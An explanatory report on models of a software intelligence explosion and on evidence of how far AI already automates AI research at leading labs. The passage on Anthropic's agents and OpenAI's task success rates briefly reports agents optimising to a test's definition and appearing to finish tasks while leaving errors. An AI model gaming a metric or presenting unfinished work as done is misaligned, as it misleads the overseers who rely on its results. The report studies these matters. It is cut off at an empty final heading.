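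In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how little feedback would produce a singularity. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplied the speed of computers, and that faster computers produced knowledge faster. This model produced a singularity, but he called the first assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions. The model still produced a singularity if computing power rose with the square of knowledge, but growth was only exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge.

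Four years later, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed how sharp the dividing line is. In its model, a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power. It becomes infinite at time 1 if the power is 2, at time 10 if the power is 1.1, and at time 100 if the power is 1.01. Any power above 1 eventually produces a singularity, but a power of exactly 1 never does. In the growth equation, the power is 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39 in the accelerating case.

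Moravec also found equations for growth that is faster than any ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite. In one example, x grows at a speed of x × (1 + log x). Such equations become relevant to self-improvement when we consider how long each round of improvement takes.

### Ord on the time each round takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as though every discovery immediately made every AI researcher better. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that this assumption produces the singularities. Real feedback happens in rounds. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in rounds of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. In AI, each round might take months, because developers have to design, train and deploy a better system. Ord calls the length of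 a round the generation time.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if every round takes a month and doubles A, then A grows 4,096-fold in a year. If the gains per round kept increasing, A would grow even faster but would still be finite at any given date.

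Rounds that shorten towards zero can produce a singularity, if they shorten fast enough. Ord explains this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and the next a quarter. The total time is 2 years after the first doubling, then 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and it never reaches 4 years however many doublings they complete.

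Slower shortening is not enough. If the first round took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the rounds would shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit, so infinitely many could not finish by any date. Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time the Zeno condition. His only other requirement is that A doesn't level off.

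Ord uses two extreme loops to show that shortening the rounds matters far more than making each one more productive. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A soon becomes too large to write down, but the loop never reaches a singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A, yet the loop reaches a singularity after about 101 units of time.

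Generation times depend on what is being improved. Replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while improving a model's main training run takes months. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, but these are a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of the whole loop could get arbitrarily close to zero, and he suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

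His correction removes the infinity at 19 months in the accelerating case, but an intelligence explosion in the looser sense doesn't need an infinity. The more practical effect is a delay, because the workforce improves only when it switches to new software at the end of each round. With the same λ, β and starting pace, the nine doublings take about 27 months with three-month rounds and about 36 with six-month rounds, instead of about 17. That would give people much more time to prepare, but even 36 months is far shorter than the 107 months of the fading loop.

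Growth can also accelerate without leading to a singularity. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would seem, under the older models, to be on course to become infinite. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever with the measure always staying finite. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a singularity is coming, because later rounds of improvement can make up for weak early ones or undo strong ones. Evidence about how r is changing and how short the rounds can get would be more useful than a single measurement of r.

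### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects that an explosion, if one happened, might go through four stages:

1. People do the research, and AI improves at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work. Rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

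Only the second stage resembles the explosive equations. It could end when rounds reach their minimum length or when AI reaches the ceiling. How far AI gets before then depends on where the ceiling is. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and some systems are too chaotic for it to predict. But an explosion could stop far short of perfect reasoning. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much worse than other AI designs running on the same chip. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. The first AI in the chain may have limitations that its successors inherit.

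An intelligence explosion would therefore not necessarily produce something all-knowing. A ceiling on AI's abilities would not make the explosion safe, though. If AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and Ord thinks this would bring many of the same dangers.

### When the number grows but the ability does not

A singularity can also come from the choice of measure. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes grows tenfold each time and could go to infinity, while the success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% and can't exceed 100%. The first measure would become infinite if the system became perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, but that wouldn't make the system infinitely intelligent.

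Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly, whatever their length, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. Other systems might solve harder problems, or the same ones with far less compute.

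The same progress can accurately be described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which is used to rank players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Software quality itself has this weakness. The loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that add to economic output. AI might become superhuman at making training more efficient, where a quick test shows whether a change worked, while improving slowly at jobs without such a test. The equation would then describe a real acceleration that had little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add that the two kinds of capability are rarely so separate,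 and that progress in the narrow ones could also improve the broad ones.

### More researchers or better ones

The biggest omission in most of these models is growth in the AI's intelligence. When A measures efficiency, a higher A lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher for the same money, but each copy is no more able than before. Ord says that such a model describes a labour explosion and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats the model's results as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming cleverer.

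To account for cleverer systems, Chan and colleagues assume that better training raises effective labour in the same proportion as A, but they call this assumption questionable. If a thousand mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, cleverer systems would add more than the equation allows. Solomonoff similarly argued in 1985 that two experts in one head are worth more than two in the same room, because speech limits how much people can share, while the parts of a machine could share everything they know.

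Karthik Tadepalli, of the AI policy institute GovAI, objects to the usual equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks and tracks how many of them AI can do (capability) and how much it produces per unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, but AI never has to be able to do every task.

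Each kind of improvement has its own version of r in this model, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Even in this model, doing a task better counts as efficiency, so many poor attempts at a task can still substitute for one brilliant attempt.

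The simple growth equation also leaves out shortages of compute and data, and the months a training run can take. Economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. The equation holds the stock of chips fixed, which makes an explosion look harder than it might be, since better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips.

Whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the missing link between software and research ability. Suppose effective labour grows as A^m, where m = 1 is the usual assumption. Progress then accelerates if m × λ is greater than β. If m is 1.5, each doubling of software quality multiplies effective labour by 2.8, and the fading case above (λ = 0.7, β = 1.0) accelerates. If m is 0.7, the accelerating case above fades.

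Nobody knows what m is. Cunningham and colleagues say the "returns to intelligence" are poorly understood, as are the differences between human and AI researchers. They suggest companies might be able to measure how much research output rises with each improvement in their models, without first explaining why.

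## How strong are the limits on self-improvement?

Chan and colleagues list four obstacles that could weaken or stop the self-improvement loop. Discoveries get harder to make, experiments need compute and training needs data, some research tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take months however clever the researcher is. Researchers have rough measurements of how fast discoveries get harder and how much research depends on compute, but much less evidence on the rest.

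### Diminishing returns

A fully automated loop speeds up only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort in three branches of AI research. They estimated effort from the number of people who published papers in each branch.

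Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. The 90% intervals were 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Tadepalli lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, whose ratings provide an unusually good record of progress.

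The true values could well be lower. Companies were rapidly buying more compute in the years these estimates cover, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to software may have depended on it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so AI stops improving soon after the supply of chips stops growing. They also suggest that progress could continue if researchers looked for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies were paying for those, and a fixed stock of chips would give them good reason to change focus.

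The true value of r may also be higher, because most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out gains from later training and better tools. Counting authors could bias the estimates in either direction. For example, an important design feature of language models came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible. This biases r only if the number of missing researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted.

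The estimates also measure the efficiency of training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run a trained model. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, which fell about 3.2-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates from training to get an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading companies grew almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year, which is why his r for efficiency is only just above 1. He thinks the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. None of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

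The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at research spending instead. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last, as Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

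### Compute

If a company gains millions of AI researchers but no extra chips for their experiments, the researchers might design better experiments and waste fewer of them, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, scarce compute caps research effort, however much labour the company adds.

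Ho and Whitfill worked out the case in between, where the elasticity is exactly 1. They estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. Doubling only the labour then multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, which cuts r by two-thirds. Their central estimate for language models falls from about 1.9 to about 0.6, and their estimates for the other two fields also fall below 1.

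Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by using so much more of it per employee that its share of their costs rose. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily stand in for compute.

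The answer reverses if researchers have to test their ideas at close to the size of the largest models. Suppose a company has 100 times as much research compute as before, but its biggest training run has also grown 100-fold. It can run 100 times as many experiments of the old size, but no more near-frontier experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept shifting their spending towards compute, as though staff could not substitute for it. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

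Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They have better data for the first, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it enormously. The second version also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

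Even if compute limits how fast software can improve, that limit might be high. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the limit to twofold, and an elasticity near zero allows almost no speed-up. Researchers have not established the elasticity, so a compute bottleneck could either prevent an intelligence explosion or only end one that had already begun.

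The main workaround is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers could reliably predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-off gain of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues note that people already extrapolate from very small runs and could plausibly learn to do it better. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly those that take the most compute to find and check.

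Companies can also buy more chips, though the explosion would then no longer come from software alone. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. Shortages of power or capital could slow that growth, and so could local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues say local opposition has led developers to cancel $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years.

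### Data

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also have little to teach a system that already outperforms them.

Developers' main response is to have AI produce its own training data. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a model can attempt a vast number of problems and train on its correct attempts. Companies also build virtual environments, like video games with a score, where a model can practise a task repeatedly. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers and, by some guesses, use about 20% of their compute to generate data.

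Davidson told Transformer that AI would probably also come to need less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that learning from so little data is possible. Davidson argues that a system that learned as efficiently could move from one digital field to another without starting again, and might need only a little human data to work in the physical world.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, thinks the necessary data often doesn't exist. AI researchers have a feel for which experiments are worth running, and engineers know how to keep an enormous computing cluster working, but much of this knowledge is unrecorded. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. In his example, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Small delays like these could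 stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, already faces a shortage of people who are very good at attacking AI systems. He needs them to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions.

Data should be less of a problem in AI research than in most fields, because an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. Biology depends on slow and costly trials in the physical world. A shortage of data might therefore do more to keep AI's abilities from spreading to other fields than to stop the self-improvement loop, unless Reed is right that good judgement in research also has to come from experience.

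### Tasks that resist automation

The loop can get round the bottleneck of human work if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model research fields as a network in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). Progress in one field helps the others, so feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so together. As Chan and colleagues summarise the paper, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained beyond AI.

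Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and hardware progress by 0.4%, and that 1% better hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither field can accelerate by itself, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so growth accelerates. This route needs new chips, so it would be delayed until factories could produce them.

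Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of research is shrinking from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. He assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Using 96 tasks METR had timed skilled people on, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people, so three doublings would leave them only about 6% of their current work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace three doublings would take about 13 months. But he attributes only 46% of that growth to software and the rest to bigger training runs. With compute fixed, three doublings would take well over two years. The 60% figure could also be anywhere from 30% to 73%, and the tasks METR can time may not be the hardest to automate.

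METR also gave AI agents a large budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, in an experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns fell much more slowly for human contributors, and each 1% speed-up cost roughly $2,500. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about agents in general, but they fit the worry that AI quickly uses up the easy ideas.

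### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the accelerating case described earlier, the third doubling of software quality took 2.6 months, so by that point software quality would more than double during a single training run. Runs this long would also keep the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop, from falling very far.

Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by shortening the training runs. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so each round could take less time than the last. For instance, if a new method halves the compute needed, developers can reach the same ability in six weeks instead of three months, but they give up the better model that three months of training with the new method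 would have produced. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow an explosion, or on how much these workarounds would help.

### How strong the loop is now

Estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is today, while people and experiments still account for most of the research effort. They multiply three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage rise in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

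1. **Research effort to software efficiency.** Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, and so have staff numbers and compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set this elasticity at 1.
2. **Software efficiency to capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. On their scale the elasticity is 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
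3. **Capability to research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence on this one, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is above 1. The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Seven such gains compound to nearly a threefold rise in research effort, roughly what the next tripling of efficiency requires.

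A recent figure comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff put the gain at fourfold, which is 9% a point when spread evenly over the 16 points. Seven gains of 9% would less than double research effort, so the loop would fade if companies stopped adding staff and chips. The loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

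The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and speeding up engineers' work raises total research effort by less, because research also depends on experiments. But the return could have risen recently even if the average is low. If, hypothetically, AI had contributed nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, each recent point would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

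The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Putting each into their formula, with everything else unchanged, moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
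| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right, a return of 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Unless efficiency growth has sped up to match, companies are getting less progress for their effort than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher.

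### A wider gap

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As Smith summarises the argument, AI can so far automate only short stretches of research, and each gain in its ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Continued acceleration would also require exponentially more compute and money. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

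Much of the difference between Naam's figure and 1.7 could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain as a generous figure, to show that even this would fall short. In their formula, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to a gain of only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over the same 16 points, close to the 1.4-fold to twofold gains that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. So anyone who trusts the METR survey more than Anthropic's staff will end up closer to Naam. A more pessimistic view of diminishing returns would widen the gap further, since halving the return to research doubles the factor by which the loop falls short.

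Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR has since examined unpublished data from Anthropic and reported an acceleration in late 2025 that faster growth in training compute could not explain. Its researchers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, which outsiders can't check. Their finding is evidence that the loop is getting stronger. But Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout, so the finding doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating without those additions.

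### What the companies could measure

AI companies could answer many of these questions from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Outsiders have almost no figures for the last of these. The group also asks for the training compute of models built since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and for measurements at several model sizes, which would show whether improvements depend on scale.

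A company could test whether labour can replace compute by giving randomly chosen research teams extra staff, extra compute or both, and comparing their progress. The experiment would be cheaper with AI labour in place of human staff. The company could spend even less by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected extra researchers to achieve little without more compute, that would support Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version.

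Estimating the missing third elasticity would take another experiment, in which researchers are randomly assigned an older or a newer model. The company would need to compare how much research they finished, not just how quickly they wrote code. Outside researchers could run small versions of these experiments, but Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether a method works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

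## How much AI research does AI already do?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and running many of their experiments, but people still came up with nearly all the main ideas. The companies' models were improving faster than before, with measured speedups ranging from about 17% at OpenAI to about 90% at Anthropic.

No company has published the randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues asked for. The evidence comes from public tests, company records and what staff say about their own work, all of which can mislead.

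### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how much work AI can do by itself. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to show how a system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A system may finish such tasks much faster than people do.

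Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, according to Anthropic. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The horizon of the best systems at first doubled about every seven months, but more recently it has doubled every three to four months, depending on the period measured. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8, and every three months by 16.

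A system that succeeds only half the time still needs supervision. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at either success rate, so the choice of rate affects the horizon's length much more than its growth.

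METR cannot measure time horizons far beyond 16 hours with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, it needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Very long tasks are scarce, partly because timing each one takes a skilled person days. Once a system can do most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how the researchers extend the curve. This was already a problem with Opus 4.5, whose range of possible horizons stretched past 20 hours, probably because METR had too little data. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

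The tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, unlike much research. Cunningham and colleagues note that on AI research tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but do poorly at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, though the researchers need hours or days.

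### Code and experiments at Anthropic

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

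By mid-2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own, though not all agreed. *My picture of the present in AI*, however, describes AI-written code as generally sloppier and less reliable, and says that often nobody fully understands how it fits into the larger system. These flaws may matter less in research than elsewhere, since many experiments are small, disposable projects.

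Anthropic gives each new model the same test of experimental skill. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speed-up in training a real model is unlikely. The comparison between models is more useful, and it shows that they have become much better at improving something when the goal and the score are fixed in advance.

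Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments from real work sessions in early 2026 when a person working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the person's. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025.

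These were moments when the person was unusually easy to beat. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time. How often AI would make the better choice in ordinary work depends on how often people go wrong. If researchers made the wrong choice in one decision out of ten and these success rates held, AI would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time, which would make it useful for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researchers.

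Anthropic later tried to measure all of its AI research in one index, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The rating scale, from Epoch AI, runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human involvement).

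At level 4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at this level or above rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. The index also doesn't show how much each task matters, so the 74% of work that Claude did not lead could include most of the decisions that determine whether a new model is any good.

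### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) is the source of the figures below for technical questions and training environments.

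| Kind of task | Completed by agents unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

Watching a training run for signs of trouble is useful but fairly routine. Agents did much worse at building the complicated software that the company's other work depends on. An agent may also appear to finish a task but leave mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out.

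Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't compare successive models on the same tasks. OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures exaggerate the progress if researchers learned to hand over tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work as the year went on, which makes the second possibility plausible.

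The September report also counted tasks that agents completed with human help. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases, so these figures depend partly on the classifier's accuracy.

In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from half a day in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea raises them as much as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

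### Results on new research problems

The best result for AI on an open research problem comes from Anthropic, which in April 2026 had a team of Claude agents work on how a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22.50 an hour.

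The agents thought of and ran all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result also didn't fully carry over to the large models that Anthropic sells. The agents had become very good at solving the problem as the test defined it, which is less valuable than solving it in those models.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of how well AI does research. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with human ones, but Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that AI had a range of weaknesses, both in judging what research is worth doing and in carrying it out.

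Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards for accepting papers than the main conference.

With so few examples, nobody can work out how often AI would succeed at research in general.

### Why self-reports mislead

Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

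The clearest evidence that programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work is a 2025 METR trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

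The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that today's much stronger agents slow people down. Its finding about self-reports may hold for longer. The programmers had just finished the work and knew their projects well, but they still misjudged whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down.

Staff opinions can also make AI look less capable than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of one of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of its tests had become too easy to settle the question. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, how it framed the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also pointed out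 that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully replace a researcher.

### From faster coding to faster progress

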